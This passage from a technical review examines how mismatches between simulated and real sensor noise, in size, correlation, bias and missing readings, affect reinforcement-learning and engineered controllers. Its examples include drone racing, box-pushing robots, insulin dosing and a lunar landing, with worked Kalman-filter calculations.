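Without bias, either filter raised the noise-free policy from two successes to five. Five flights are too few to rank the policies. If the two were equally good, all three failures in the first row would still fall on the noise-free policy one time in twelve. The effect of adding 0.8 m of noise to a biased reading is much clearer. Each policy succeeded in all five flights with the added noise and in none without it. If the noise made no difference, the chance of that split would be 1 in 252 for each policy. The flights do not show whether the effect holds on other courses or with other biases.

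The success criterion may explain why the noise helps, although Joshi and colleagues do not test this. An attempt counts as a success the first time the drone comes within 10 cm of the target. A bias of 0.15 m on both axes shifts the drone's apparent position by 21 cm, so a drone that flies accurately on these readings stops outside the target area and stays there until time runs out. Random noise makes it wander around the wrong point, which can bring it within 10 cm of the target. If this explanation is right, the same noise would help much less in a task that required the drone to stay at the target. Finding a suitable amount of noise also took trials at a known bias, which an engineer could simply subtract.

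### Learning to disregard a sensor

A policy with several sensors can also stop using one that is noisy. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, found an example in five simulated walking, running and swimming tasks. They used soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards some randomness in the policy's actions. They trained one set of policies on exact readings and another with Gaussian noise of 0.2 on a single sensor, the first in the list of observations. They then tested both sets with varying amounts of noise on that sensor, and with two faults in which it output only zeros or only a large constant.

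Policies trained on exact readings rapidly got worse under noise and under the faults. Training with sensor noise reduced this decline. Raffin and colleagues conclude that the policies trained with noise had learned to disregard the sensor, while those trained without it had become highly sensitive to a reading they did not need. A controller with no sensors supports their view that the reading was unnecessary. It moved each joint along a fixed, repeating wave, with about a dozen adjustable parameters, and performed about as well as PPO across the five tasks.

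In terms of the linear example, training had brought the gain on one sensor close to zero. This is a good response if the sensor is always noisy and the others suffice. But the policy can't use the sensor if it later becomes accurate, and the training score won't reveal a problem if the sensor matters only in situations that are rare in training. Raffin and colleagues infer from performance that the policy ignored the sensor, and they trained at only one noise level, so their results do not show how much noise makes a policy ignore a sensor.

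A SAC policy trained without noise slowed from 0.81 to 0.04 metres per second when transferred to a real four-legged robot. This is weak evidence about sensor noise because the simulation also omitted motor dynamics, and the policy's rapid, jerky commands suited the real robot badly.

### When training with noise prevents learning

In other experiments, training with noise made policies worse. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used the cart-pole task, in which a controller keeps a pole upright by pushing the cart beneath it. They trained policies with PPO and with RAP, a method that trains against a population of adversaries, for a million steps at several levels of white noise, then tested each policy at several levels. Policies trained on exact readings performed fairly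 well on noisy ones. When training included any observation noise, the average score fell to nearly zero. Glossop and colleagues suggest that a policy may be unable to learn the behaviour of the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

Two details affect what we can conclude from this collapse. The score for each step is the exponential of the negative cost, so it is close to zero for any large error. A policy that keeps the pole up but far from the centre could score almost as badly as one that drops it. Glossop and colleagues also extended training to 2 million steps to check whether the policies had needed more of it, and performance got worse. They report this check only for disturbances to the cart-pole's motion, not for observation noise.

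The same paper reports a way to make policies more robust to noise without training on it. In a supplementary test, Glossop and colleagues varied the pole's length and mass and the cart's mass during training. When they later added noise to both observations and actions, ordinary PPO had an error of 2.53, while the policies trained on varied cart-poles had errors between 0.35 and 0.63. The spread around the 2.53 figure was more than twice the figure itself, so a few very bad runs may account for much of the difference.

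In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC for a million steps on three simulated tasks, with five runs per setting. Mild observation noise strongly impaired learning on the two harder tasks, a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. They present this as confirmation of Glossop and colleagues' finding, but their main results do not vary test noise separately from training noise. Some of the decline may therefore come from acting on noisier readings rather than from poorer learning.

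Bordne and Biedenkapp's next experiment shows that part of the decline was avoidable. Neural networks can lose plasticity, the ability to keep learning from new data, so they tried to preserve it by resetting the networks to new random weights every 200,000 steps. Averaged over the three tasks, the advantage of resetting grew with the observation noise. Resets don't make the readings any less noisy, so the runs without resets must have performed worse than those readings allowed.

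On the quadruped, most of the runs that learned nothing had lost nearly all their plasticity. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, SAC's estimates of future reward also grew out of control, and training did not recover. The estimates did not grow comparably on the humanoid, where resets gave no advantage at that noise level. On the third and easiest task, a two-legged walker, noise left the networks more plastic on average. Bordne and Biedenkapp suggest that the noise acted as a mild regulariser, preventing the policy from settling too early on a simple behaviour.

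### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | Algorithm | Task | Readings with noise | Effect of noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossop and colleagues | PPO, RAP | Cart-pole | All four | Score near zero |
| Joshi and colleagues | PPO | Drone navigation | Position | Helped at 0.1 m, harmed at 1.0 m |
| Raffin and colleagues | SAC | Five locomotion tasks | One sensor | Helped when that sensor was noisy or faulty |
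| Bordne and Biedenkapp | SAC | Three locomotion tasks | All | Strongly impaired learning on the two harder tasks |

The choice of algorithm cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because PPO appears on both sides of it and so does SAC.

The scale of the noise is a better candidate. Joshi and colleagues got opposite results from the same algorithm and task when they changed the training noise from 0.1 m to 1.0 m. But scale is hard to compare between studies because the readings have different units. On a cart-pole, an error of 0.1 is 10 cm in the cart's position but nearly 6 degrees in the pole's angle. Bordne and Biedenkapp used the same noise level for every reading, which they list as a limitation. A level that is mild for most readings may swamp one that the policy needs. Raffin and colleagues' noise of 0.2 was nominally four times the level that ruined training on the quadruped,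 but it affected only one sensor, which the policy could do without.

The effect of noise also depends on the task. Bordne and Biedenkapp used the same algorithm and noise levels across their three tasks, and noise impaired learning much more on the two harder ones. The linear example suggests one reason. Noise in training favours a weak response to each reading, and a drone that responds weakly still drifts towards its target. An upright pole falls if the response is too weak, so a cart-pole controller can't weaken its response as much. This explanation fits the results of Joshi and colleagues and Glossop and colleagues, but their experiments also differ in noise scale, scoring and length of training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the task.

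Training length could still be the explanation. The drone policies trained for 5 million steps, five times as many as the cart-pole policies in the main comparison. A network needs more examples to average out noisy inputs, but more steps may not be enough if learning breaks down, as it did on the quadruped.

Memory could also help. The drone policies act only on the current reading, and the only memory in those experiments came from filters that Joshi and colleagues added after training. Although the policies had not been trained on filtered readings, either filter raised the low-noise policy's success rate from 56% to about 70% at 3 m of noise.

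## What if the noise has the right size but the wrong form?

Memory helps a controller to the extent that errors cancel across readings, which is why filters helped Joshi and colleagues' drones against random noise but not a constant bias. Real sensors often fall between these cases, with errors that persist for a while and then change. A noise model can match such a sensor's variance exactly and still lead to wrong predictions.

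### What averaging is worth

Suppose a drone hovers while its range finder takes 25 readings, each with an error standard deviation of 5 cm. If the errors are independent, the average of the readings has a standard deviation of 5/√25 = 1 cm. Now suppose that each error resembles the one before it:

v(t+1) = ρ v(t) + e(t)

Here e is fresh white noise and ρ is the correlation between neighbouring errors. Errors k steps apart then have a correlation of ρᵏ, and the variance of the average of n readings is

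(R/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) ρᵏ], summed over k from 1 to n − 1

For independent errors the bracket equals 1. For n = 25 and ρ = 0.9 it equals 12.3, so the average of the 25 readings is only as precise as the average of 25/12.3, or about two, independent ones. Its standard deviation is 3.5 cm instead of 1 cm, and reducing that to 1 cm would take about 465 readings. Sampling faster does not help. If the range finder takes 50 readings in the same time, neighbouring errors are closer together and their correlation rises to 0.95, so the average is still only as precise as that of about two independent readings.

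The variance of the range finder's errors matches the simulator's setting, so an engineer who compared only the variances would miss the problem. A policy with memory that trained on white noise has learned to treat an average of 25 readings as if its error were 1 cm, so it will act on that average too strongly. A Kalman filter makes the same mistake, because its computed variance shrinks as though the errors in the readings were independent.

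### The worked example with errors that persist

In the one-dimensional example, a controller trained for R = 2 has a gain K of 0.5, and training predicts a variance of 2 for the drone's deviation x. That prediction treats each new error v(t) as independent of x(t). With correlated noise, x(t) already contains the controller's responses to earlier errors, and those errors resemble v(t). A reading that is too high makes the controller push the drone down, so the covariance of x and v, called C here, is negative:

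C = −ρKR / (1 − ρ(1 − K))

V = (K²R + Q − 2K(1 − K)C) / (K(2 − K))

With ρ = 0.9 and R still 2, C is −1.64 and V, the variance of x, is 3.1. The correlated noise adds 1.76 to this variance, compared with 0.67 for white noise of the same size. It adds more because each error persists long enough for the controller to move the drone most of the way to the wrong height, whereas a white error is gone before the next correction.

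A constant sensor bias b shifts the average of x by −b, whatever the gain K. Once the average has settled at a value m, it must satisfy m = (1 − K)m − Kb, which gives m = −b. For example, if a range finder reads 3 cm too high, the controller holds the drone 3 cm below its target height.

| Sensor error | Average of x | Variance of x | Chance of being beyond 6 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, R = 2 (as in training) | 0 | 2 | 0.002% |
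| Correlation 0.9, R = 2 | 0 | 3.1 | 0.06% |
| White, R = 11 | 0 | 5 | 0.7% |
| White, R = 2, plus a constant 3 cm | −3 | 2 | 1.7% |

Correlation alone makes violations about 30 times as frequent as in training. The last two rows have the same mean squared error (2 + 3² = 11), but the drone exceeds the limit more than twice as often with the biased sensor as with the white one. This happens even though the variance of x with the biased sensor is exactly the value predicted in training. The controller also moves the drone until the biased readings average zero, which is one reason such errors can go undetected.

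Retuning the gain reduces the variance only slightly. For the correlated noise, the best rule of the form u = −K y has a gain of about 0.8 and gives a variance of 2.96. An engineer who thought the sensor was just noisier and lowered the gain to 0.2 would raise the variance to 4.1. Even a controller with memory, designed for the exact correlation, could only reach 2.8, so most of the rise from 2 to 3.1 comes from the sensor, not the wrong noise model. The wrong noise model still causes wrong predictions. The filter computes an error variance of 1 for its estimate, but the actual value is 2.1.

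In this example, memory doesn't help with the constant bias. A drone at −3 cm with a bias of 3 cm produces the same readings as a drone at 0 cm with no bias, so the controller needs a second source of information to distinguish them.

### Noise per step and noise per episode

One robotics experiment compared the two forms of noise at equal size. In *Nonprehensile Planar Manipulation through Reinforcement Learning with Multimodal Categorical Exploration*, Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2023) trained a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, to push a box across a table to a target position and orientation. During training, the simulator added two errors to each observed position and angle, one drawn at every step and the other drawn once per episode. Both errors had standard deviations of 0.1 cm for position and 0.02 radians for angle.

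They then tested this one policy on a grid of noise levels, with 1,000 episodes for each combination. An episode succeeded if the box came to rest within 0.75 cm and 0.17 radians (about 10 degrees) of the target in 30 seconds. These are the results when only one form of noise was present.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Success, new error every step | Success, one error per episode |
|---|---|---|
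| 0.1 cm, 0.02 rad | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| 0.3 cm, 0.06 rad | 99.4% | 95.7% |
| 0.45 cm, 0.09 rad | 99.0% | 84.5% |

At the largest noise level, the policy took an average of 5.4 seconds to reach the target with per-step noise and 9.1 seconds with per-episode noise, compared with 4.9 seconds on exact readings. It was trained on equal amounts of both forms, so unfamiliarity with fixed errors cannot explain the gap. Memory let the policy average out errors 4.5 times as large as those in training, but only if they changed at every step.

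The 84.5% success rate is higher than one might expect. If the policy always brought the box exactly to where the target appeared to be, the fixed error alone would put the box outside the tolerances in about 29% of episodes, but the policy failed in only about half as many. It either passed through the true target area on the way or kept adjusting until it found it. Extra per-step noise also helped, as it had with Joshi and colleagues' biased drones. With the fixed error at its largest, per-step noise of 0.3 cm and 0.06 radians raised success from 84.5% to 91.3%, far more than chance would produce in 1,000 episodes. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that varied observations trigger useful behaviour. Success may also be easier because it requires reaching the target only once, as was suggested for the drones.

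### Errors across many sensors

A controller can also average over several sensors at one moment, and this too depends on how their errors are distributed. Turan and Jäschke (2024), in *Closed-loop training of static output feedback neural network controllers for large systems*, simulated a distillation column, which separates two liquids by boiling point. Neural networks without memory adjusted two flows to keep both products 99% pure. One network received all 30 available measurements, another received nine that an automatic procedure selected, and a third received four temperatures that the researchers chose from engineering practice.

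During training, the simulator drew each measurement's error from a truncated normal distribution and held it constant for the whole run. The networks could not learn to recognise a fixed error, because they had no memory and any error could accompany any state. In tests with noise from the same distribution, the 30-input and four-input networks performed about equally, with average costs of 0.0096 and 0.0094, while the nine-input network's was 0.0157.

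Turan and Jäschke then tested the networks with errors only at the extreme ends of the distributions. The 30-input network now regulated the temperatures worst and its commands varied most, while the four-input network performed best. Turan and Jäschke suggest that the larger network had learned to combine measurements so that their errors offset one another, and that this stopped working under the new distribution. But the test changed the size of the errors as well as their form. The extremes lie about 3.3 standard deviations from zero, so the errors were much larger than in training. If the 30 errors still had independent signs, they would cancel in the same proportion as before, and the explanation would have to involve the networks' nonlinear response to large inputs.

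The same study also shows that a single run with fixed errors can mislead. In one such run, the 30-input network's cost was 0.0079, better than the 0.0092 it achieved on exact readings, but its average over many sets of errors was 0.0096. A run with fixed errors samples only one set however long it lasts, while a long run with white noise samples thousands of errors. Developers therefore need many separate runs to learn how a controller handles bias.

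### Swift: learning the form of the error from real flights

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known attempt to reproduce the form of real errors in training. Its autonomous drone, Swift, raced three human champions on a seven-gate course, using only its onboard camera and inertial sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time by half a second.

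Swift's policy receives an estimate of the drone's position, velocity and orientation. This estimate comes mostly from visual-inertial odometry, which tracks how features move across the camera image and combines this with accelerometer and gyroscope readings. At racing speed the images blur, the odometry loses features, and its estimate drifts. A separate neural network detects the corners of the gates, whose positions are known, and a Kalman filter uses these detections to estimate the drift and subtract it. The remaining errors persist over time and depend on where the drone is and how it is moving, so white noise is a poor model of them.

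Kaufmann and colleagues built a model of these errors in four steps.

1. They trained a policy in simulation with PPO for 100 million steps, on exact states.
2. They flew it on the real course for three runs, about 50 seconds in total. The policy received precise positions from an external motion-capture system, so estimation errors could not disturb the flight, while the drone recorded its own odometry.
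3. They subtracted the true states from the odometry's estimates and fitted a Gaussian process to the differences in each of nine quantities, three each for position, velocity and orientation. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, in this case functions that give the error for each true state. States close together receive similar errors.
4. They put these models into the simulator, along with a correction to the simulated flight dynamics, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

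Swift's simulator draws a whole error function at random, whereas a white-noise simulator draws a new number at each step. As the simulated drone moves smoothly along the course, the error therefore changes smoothly too. Different draws give different plausible patterns of drift, so the policy cannot simply memorise the one from the real flights. After a second round of flights and fine-tuning, lap times differed by only about 0.02 seconds.

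The evidence that this mattered comes from simulation. Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three alternatives: a policy trained on exact states, one trained with randomised observations and dynamics, and a designed controller. The designed controller followed a precomputed fastest path using model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first part of each plan. With exact states and simple dynamics, every method completed the course, and the designed controller was fastest. When the simulator replaced the exact states with noisy ones drawn from the fitted error model, Swift still completed the course, slightly more slowly, but none of the three alternatives finished a lap.

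This comparison favoured Swift, which had trained on the same error model that the test used. In a fairer version, where every method had access to the model's predictions, all three alternatives got further round the course, but only Swift completed it reliably. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that Swift also took account of the model's uncertainty. Their comparison includes no policy trained on white noise with the same variance as the fitted errors, so it shows that a realistic noise model helps but doesn't separate the effect of the noise's form from that of its size. The randomised policy's failure does suggest that arbitrary variation is not enough.

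The fitted model applies only to the conditions in which the drone collected the data. The errors depend on the course, the drone and its sensors. A change in lighting can also make Swift's perception fail.

### Racing without knowledge of the true position

Swift's method needs motion capture to measure the estimator's errors, but later racing teams have had to work without it. At a competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, the organisers provided no external tracking and did not let teams measure the course precisely. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system, which beat three human world champions using a single camera and inertial sensors.

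The developers varied the drone's physical parameters widely in training, often by 40 or 50%, but trained the policy on exact states, without modelling estimation errors. They name this as a limitation, since perfect estimates are never available in deployment. As one would expect when noise is understated, simulated lap times closely matched real ones, but simulated crash rates were less reliable because the simulator did not reproduce the vision errors that sometimes caused real crashes.

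The team focused on removing errors from the estimate rather than training the policy to tolerate them. To correct for delay, for example, the filter applies each position fix to the moment when the camera took the image, then replays the inertial readings that have arrived since. In simulation, the typical position error was 10 cm with this correction and 29 cm when the filter treated each fix as current.

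Saturation was more dangerous. In hard turns, the drone's acceleration and vibration exceeded the accelerometer's limit of 16 times gravity. The saturated sensor often produced inconsistent readings, some with extreme errors, instead of holding its maximum value. A single variance cannot describe a sensor that is accurate for most of a lap but very wrong for a fraction of a second. The Kalman filter treated these readings as reliable, so its estimate diverged and several drones crashed. The developers then added a check that compares each acceleration reading with the value predicted from the motor speeds and the drone's motion. If the two differ by more than 22 m/s², the filter uses the prediction and increases its stated uncertainty, so that it relies more on the camera.

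The policy that won the time trial crashed in two of four flights before this change and in none of three after it. Seven flights are too few to prove an improvement, since both crashes would fall in the first four flights by chance more than a quarter of the time. Replaying the recorded data from one crash through both filters gives stronger evidence. The corrected filter traced the drone's real path into the gate, while the original filter placed the drone elsewhere.

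Bosello, Pinzarrone and colleagues (2025), in *On Your Own*, also avoided fitting errors to a known true position. Their Kalman filter estimates the odometry's drift and uses the gates to correct it. A second filter adds inertial readings 500 times a second, which makes the estimate smooth enough for a designed MPC controller. The drone's best lap on a course without external tracking took 5.60 seconds, compared with 5.04 for a professional pilot, who won their head-to-head race. Drift can still grow between gates, but these systems can remove it because the gates supply a second source of information, which the drone in the worked example lacked.

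Walking robots have similar errors and fewer landmarks to correct them. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion*, Bao, Peng and Zhou (2025) list drifting bias, correlated noise, delays, irregular timing and dropouts among the effects of real sensing and filtering. They report that policies trained on perfect states become brittle on hardware, and they recommend training on the kind of estimate the robot will have, including these kinds of errors.

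### Glucose monitors and a lunar lander

In automated insulin delivery, a persistent sensor error can change the dose in the harmful direction. A continuous glucose monitor sends readings to a controller that sets an insulin pump. The monitor's errors are correlated in time, partly because its readings are delayed. If a patient's glucose falls by 2 milligrams per decilitre each minute and the reading is 5 minutes old, every reading is 10 milligrams per decilitre too high for as long as the fall continues. The controller therefore gives too much insulin just when the patient needs less. Averaging several readings would make this worse, because the older ones are higher still. The controller cannot take back a dose, and insulin injected under the skin has its greatest effect only after about an hour.

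Missing readings also depart from a simple noise model, since an absent reading has no error variance. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery*, tested a controller on ten simulated patients. With normal readings, the worst-affected patients spent 11.0% of the time with glucose below the safe range. When the simulator removed 5% of readings at random, this rose to 37.4%, even though the controller allowed for missing readings when it compared possible doses. The result comes from one controller in one simulator and does not show how real patients would fare.

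In March 2025, Intuitive Machines' lunar lander Athena came down on its side near the Moon's south pole. According to Spaceflight Now's *Intuitive Machines’ CEO points to issues that prevented upright touchdown* (2025), chief executive Steve Altemus named three main causes: noise and distortion in the laser altimeter's signal; long shadows and dim light, which made the landing system less precise; and crater recognition based on images taken from 100 km up, where craters look different than they do near the surface. The case shows that controllers designed by engineers, as Athena's was, also depend on assumptions about their sensors. It is not an example of a policy trained by reinforcement learning failing after simulation. Altemus gave no figures for the altimeter's errors, so it is unclear whether their size or their form was the greater problem.

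It was the company's second landing with altimeter trouble. SpacePolicyOnline's *IM-2’s Imperfect Landing Due to Altimeter Interference, South Pole Lighting Conditions* (2025) reports that its first lander tipped over in 2024 after its laser altimeter did not work properly and it touched down too fast. For the third landing, the company has added redundant altimeters of different types. Using different types matters because two identical altimeters exposed to the same interference may make the same error, and averaging their readings would then be little more accurate than using one.

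## Should the policy receive raw readings, an estimate, or an estimate with its uncertainty?

Of the controllers described so far, Joshi and colleagues' drones acted on the latest reading, the box-pushing robot on a history of readings, and Swift on a filtered estimate. Developers can also give the policy the filter's estimate along with its error covariance. The choice of input determines which part of the controller depends on the assumed noise, and so what an engineer has to change when the real sensor differs from the simulated one.

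| Policy input | Where the noise assumption sits | Remedy for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | The policy's response to a reading | Retrain the policy |
| History of readings | The policy's weighting of old and new readings | Retrain the policy |
| Estimate | The filter's Q and R, and any safety margin the policy has learned | Correct R, and retrain if the task has hard limits |
| Estimate with covariance | The filter's Q and R, which affect both inputs | Correct R, if training covered the new covariance |

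If a usable model of the motion exists, an estimate is usually a better input than raw readings, because an engineer can correct the filter's measurement noise covariance, R, without retraining the policy. Adding the estimate's covariance to the input can help in tasks with hard limits or long gaps between readings, but only if the filter computes it correctly.

### Latest readings and histories

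In the worked example, the rule u = −K y uses one number, K, both to estimate the drone's deviation and to correct it. If training set K to 0.5 for R = 2 but the real R is 20, an engineer has no separate estimating step to adjust.

A recurrent policy has a memory, which it updates from the memory's previous value, the last action and the new reading. The Kalman filter has the same structure. For the drone, its update is

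new estimate = (1 − K)(old estimate + u) + K y

A recurrent network can therefore learn to act as a filter without anyone specifying the measurement noise covariance R. Ideally, its memory would encode the belief, the probability of each possible state given the whole history. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan (2025) explain in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* that the belief contains everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. A real memory may fall short of this, for example when one memory value corresponds to two different beliefs, which they call aliasing.

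Many developers use a fixed window of recent readings instead of a recurrent network, and choosing the window's length means assuming a noise level. After allowing for the actions taken since, a Kalman estimate with gain K gives a reading from k cycles ago a weight of K(1 − K)ᵏ. With K = 0.5, the latest three readings carry 88% of the weight. With K = 0.2, which corresponds to a noisier sensor, they carry 49%, and reaching 88% takes ten readings. A window of three that suits the simulated sensor can be too short for a noisier real one.

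*To Distill or Decide?* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) defines the loss from a short window as the difference between the belief based on the last L steps and the belief based on the full history. If this difference is small, ordinary reinforcement learning on the window should work well. However, the running time of the algorithm with a proven guarantee grows exponentially with L.

A recurrent policy trained at several noise levels could learn to infer the current level from the scatter of its readings, which a plain Kalman filter cannot do. Training at a single level does not reward this ability. The box-pushing policy still coped with independent errors larger than those in training, but this result covers only one policy on one task.

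### When an estimate is enough

For linear systems with a quadratic cost and Gaussian noise, the separation principle states that the best controller takes the Kalman filter's estimate and applies the rule that would be best if the true state were known. Engineers can therefore design the rule and the filter separately. Engelsman and Klein (2026) write in *Estimation-Aware Control on Quadrotor State Manifolds via Anisotropic Covariance Filtering* that modern guidance and control systems rely heavily on this principle and treat the estimate as if it were the true state.

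The drone shows why the principle holds. Suppose the estimate of its deviation is x̂ and the error in that estimate has variance S. After an action u, the average squared deviation in the next cycle is

(x̂ + u)² + S + Q

The uncertainty S raises the cost by an amount that no action can change, so u = −x̂ is best whether S is 1 or 100. Actions also cannot improve later estimates, because the variance of a Kalman filter's error in a linear system does not depend on them.

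The principle also makes a mismatch easier to correct. Suppose a policy trains on exact states and learns u = −x. If the filter assumes R = 2 but the sensor's real R is 20, the variance of x is 8, the same as for the raw-reading policy trained at R = 2. Changing the filter's R to 20 lowers the variance to 5, the lowest attainable, without changing the policy.

Some developers train the policy on simulated estimates instead of exact states. The common shortcut of adding white noise to the true state misrepresents estimation error, because each estimate carries over part of the previous one's error even when the sensor noise is white. For the drone, consecutive estimation errors have a correlation of 1 − K, or 0.8 when K is 0.2. Running the real filter inside the simulator reproduces this correlation.

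### When the best action depends on the uncertainty

Now suppose a drone has to photograph a ceiling from as close as possible. Each centimetre of remaining gap costs 1, and touching the ceiling costs 1,000. The estimate of the gap has a Gaussian error with standard deviation σ. If the drone aims to stop m centimetres short, its average cost is

m + 1000 × (probability that the error exceeds m)

With an estimated gap of 20 cm to the ceiling, the drone should rise 16.5 cm if σ = 1 cm, leaving the best margin of 3.5 cm. If σ = 4 cm, the best margin is 12.1 cm, so it should rise only 7.9 cm. The best action depends on the uncertainty as well as the estimate because the penalty jumps at the ceiling instead of growing quadratically.

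If both values of σ are equally common, a policy that receives only the estimate has to use one margin for both. The best single margin is 11.2 cm, which gives an average penalty of 12.5. A policy that also receives σ can choose the right margin each time, which lowers the average penalty to 8.5.

The principle also fails when the dynamics are nonlinear. Suppose air drag grows with the square of speed, and the estimated speed is 10 m/s with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. The average squared speed is then 10² + 2² = 104, so a controller that treats the estimate as exact will undercompensate for drag by about 4% on average. Engelsman and Klein derive the general form of this error, which grows with the covariance and with the curvature of the dynamics. In nonlinear systems, actions can also affect how informative the next readings are, so a controller can sometimes do better by moving in a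 way that improves the estimate.

### Policies that receive the uncertainty

In *Learning Visuotactile Estimation and Control for Non-prehensile Manipulation under Occlusions*, Del Aguila Ferrandis, Moura and Vijayakumar (2024) returned to box-pushing with a harder sensing problem. The camera sat just above the robot's pusher and often lost sight of the box, for 10 seconds on average in simulation. During these gaps the robot had to infer the box's position from the forces on the pusher.

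A recurrent network trained on 750,000 simulated trajectories estimated a box's position and orientation and the variance of its own error. The network was then frozen and supplied the input to a policy trained with PPO. This design was compared with others.

| Training | Input in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| With the estimator | Estimate and uncertainty | 94% |
| With the estimator | Estimate | 92% |
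| With a less accurate estimator | Estimate | 64% |
| On true states | Estimate | 83% |
| By imitating the true-state policy | Readings | 38% |
| Directly on readings | Readings | 12% |

The uncertainty input added only two percentage points over three training runs, which may be chance. Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn when the estimator is unreliable just by training with it. The accuracy of the estimate mattered far more. The estimator behind the 64% result did not model its uncertainty, and its average position error was 7.6 mm, compared with 4.4 mm for the one that did. Modelling uncertainty helped mainly by improving the estimate, because the estimator could give less weight to noisy examples during training.

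Training with the estimator also changed the policy's behaviour. The policy switched the side of the box it was pushing 4.2 times per episode, compared with 2.7 for the true-state policy when the camera's view was clear. Touching a second, perpendicular side gives a lot of information about where the box is. The reward included nothing for reducing uncertainty, so the policy learned to switch sides more often because it led to more successes. On a real robot, the policy succeeded in 19 of 20 attempts with natural gaps in the camera's view, and in 7 of 10 when a person blocked the view until the end.

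Engelsman and Klein used the covariance in six hand-designed drone controllers rather than a learned policy. Their method weakens part of the feedback according to the filter's covariance, so the drone reacts less to errors that may exist only in the estimate. In simulated flights around a tilted figure of eight, it changed the tracking error by about 2% or less at 1 m/s. At 10 m/s it reduced the best controller's error by 24%, from 1.11 to 0.84 m, and the errors of the other five by 15 to 21%. The best controller's estimation error also fell by a third, although the method alters only the controller. This could not happen in a linear system, where the control rule has no effect on the filter's accuracy.

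One limitation of the method is that it first converts the covariance to correlations, which removes the size of the errors. If the filter's variance doubled in every direction, the feedback would not change. The controller therefore responds to how errors in different quantities are related, and it would not have chosen the larger margin below the ceiling.

### A wrong R makes the reported uncertainty wrong

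Both approaches depend on the uncertainty the estimator computes for its estimate. In a Kalman filter, an incorrect measurement noise covariance R affects both the estimate and its covariance.

| R in the filter | Real R | Error variance the filter computes | Actual error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 7 |
| 20 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4 | 4 |

When the filter uses R = 2, the policy receives a variance of 1 whichever sensor the drone carries. The variance doesn't reflect the mismatch between R and the sensor's actual noise, so the policy acts as aggressively as it did in training.

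An incorrect standard deviation can have severe consequences near a limit. If the filter computes 1 cm beneath the ceiling when the real value is 4 cm, the policy leaves a margin of 3.5 cm and hits the ceiling in 19% of attempts, compared with about 0.1% if it had the correct value. If the filter computes 4 cm when the real value is 1 cm, the policy stops 12.1 cm short when 3.5 cm would be enough.

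A wrong R also affects when the policy is cautious. Suppose a gap in the readings has raised the prediction variance to 20, and the filter has computed this correctly, so the policy is rightly cautious. Then one reading arrives from a sensor with a real R of 20. A filter that assumes R = 2 moves its estimate almost all the way to the reading and computes a new variance of 1.8, but the actual variance is 16.7. The policy therefore stops being cautious too soon, after a single poor reading. If the real R is 2 and the filter assumes 20, the filter computes a variance of 10 when the actual variance is 5.5, so the policy stays cautious for longer than it should.

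A learned estimator has no R to enter, but it has the same weakness. For a single quantity, Del Aguila Ferrandis and colleagues' training loss is

½ ln S + ½ (error)² / S

where S is the variance the network outputs. The average loss is smallest when S equals the average squared error in the training data, so the simulator's noise model determines S. The estimator also runs 50 times on each input with random parts of the network switched off, and adds the spread of the results to its uncertainty. This spread may grow on unfamiliar readings, but nothing guarantees that it will match the new errors. They did not check the stated uncertainty against the actual errors, and their simulated tests varied the length of the gaps, not the sensor noise. Engelsman and Klein did not test a filter with a wrong R either.

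### Adding a filter after training

If an existing policy's sensor turns out to be noisy, adding a filter takes less work than retraining. Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, tried adding a filter on a simulated chaotic flow with eight sensors and eight actuators. They built a controller for one strength of external forcing and moved it to a weaker one without retraining. The sensor noise stayed the same, but the controlled flow was calmer under the weaker forcing, so the signal shrank from about twice the size of the noise to slightly less than the noise.

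On raw readings, the controller's cost was 135, compared with 72 for a controller trained with TD3, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In a separate test, removing the noise lowered the cost from 136 to 65, so noise in the readings caused most of the problem. The controller's final step probably made it worse, because it pushes every actuator command almost to its maximum in one direction or the other. Noise that flips the sign of a small command therefore switches the actuator from nearly full force in one direction to nearly full force in the other.

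Kong and Fresca then added a linear observer, a filter with a fixed gain. It predicts the next sensor values from its previous estimate and the last action, then combines 90% of the prediction with 10% of the new reading. The cost fell to 74.9. This met their criterion for noninferiority, which required the 95% confidence interval for the increase over the baseline cost to stay below a margin they had fixed at 7.19, or 10% of the baseline cost. The interval ran from −1.09 to 7.08.

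The upper end of that interval is very close to the margin, and the comparison used eight starting conditions and a single trained baseline. Kong and Fresca also departed from their original plan by choosing the strength of the controller's final step again for the weaker forcing. They selected the observer's 10% weight at the noise level of the final test, so the result shows only how a filter well matched to that noise performs.

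A filter that ignores the controller's actions can do harm by adding lag. The drone example allows an exact comparison between a Kalman filter and a filter of this kind, which averages each new reading with its previous output. The real R is 20 throughout.

| Filter added after training | Variance of x, policy trained on exact readings | Variance of x, policy trained at R = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 8 |
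| Smoothing, 50% weight on the new reading | 13.4 | 7.3 |
| Smoothing, 10% weight on the new reading | 15.6 | 10.9 |
| Kalman filter with R = 20 | 5 | 5.3 |

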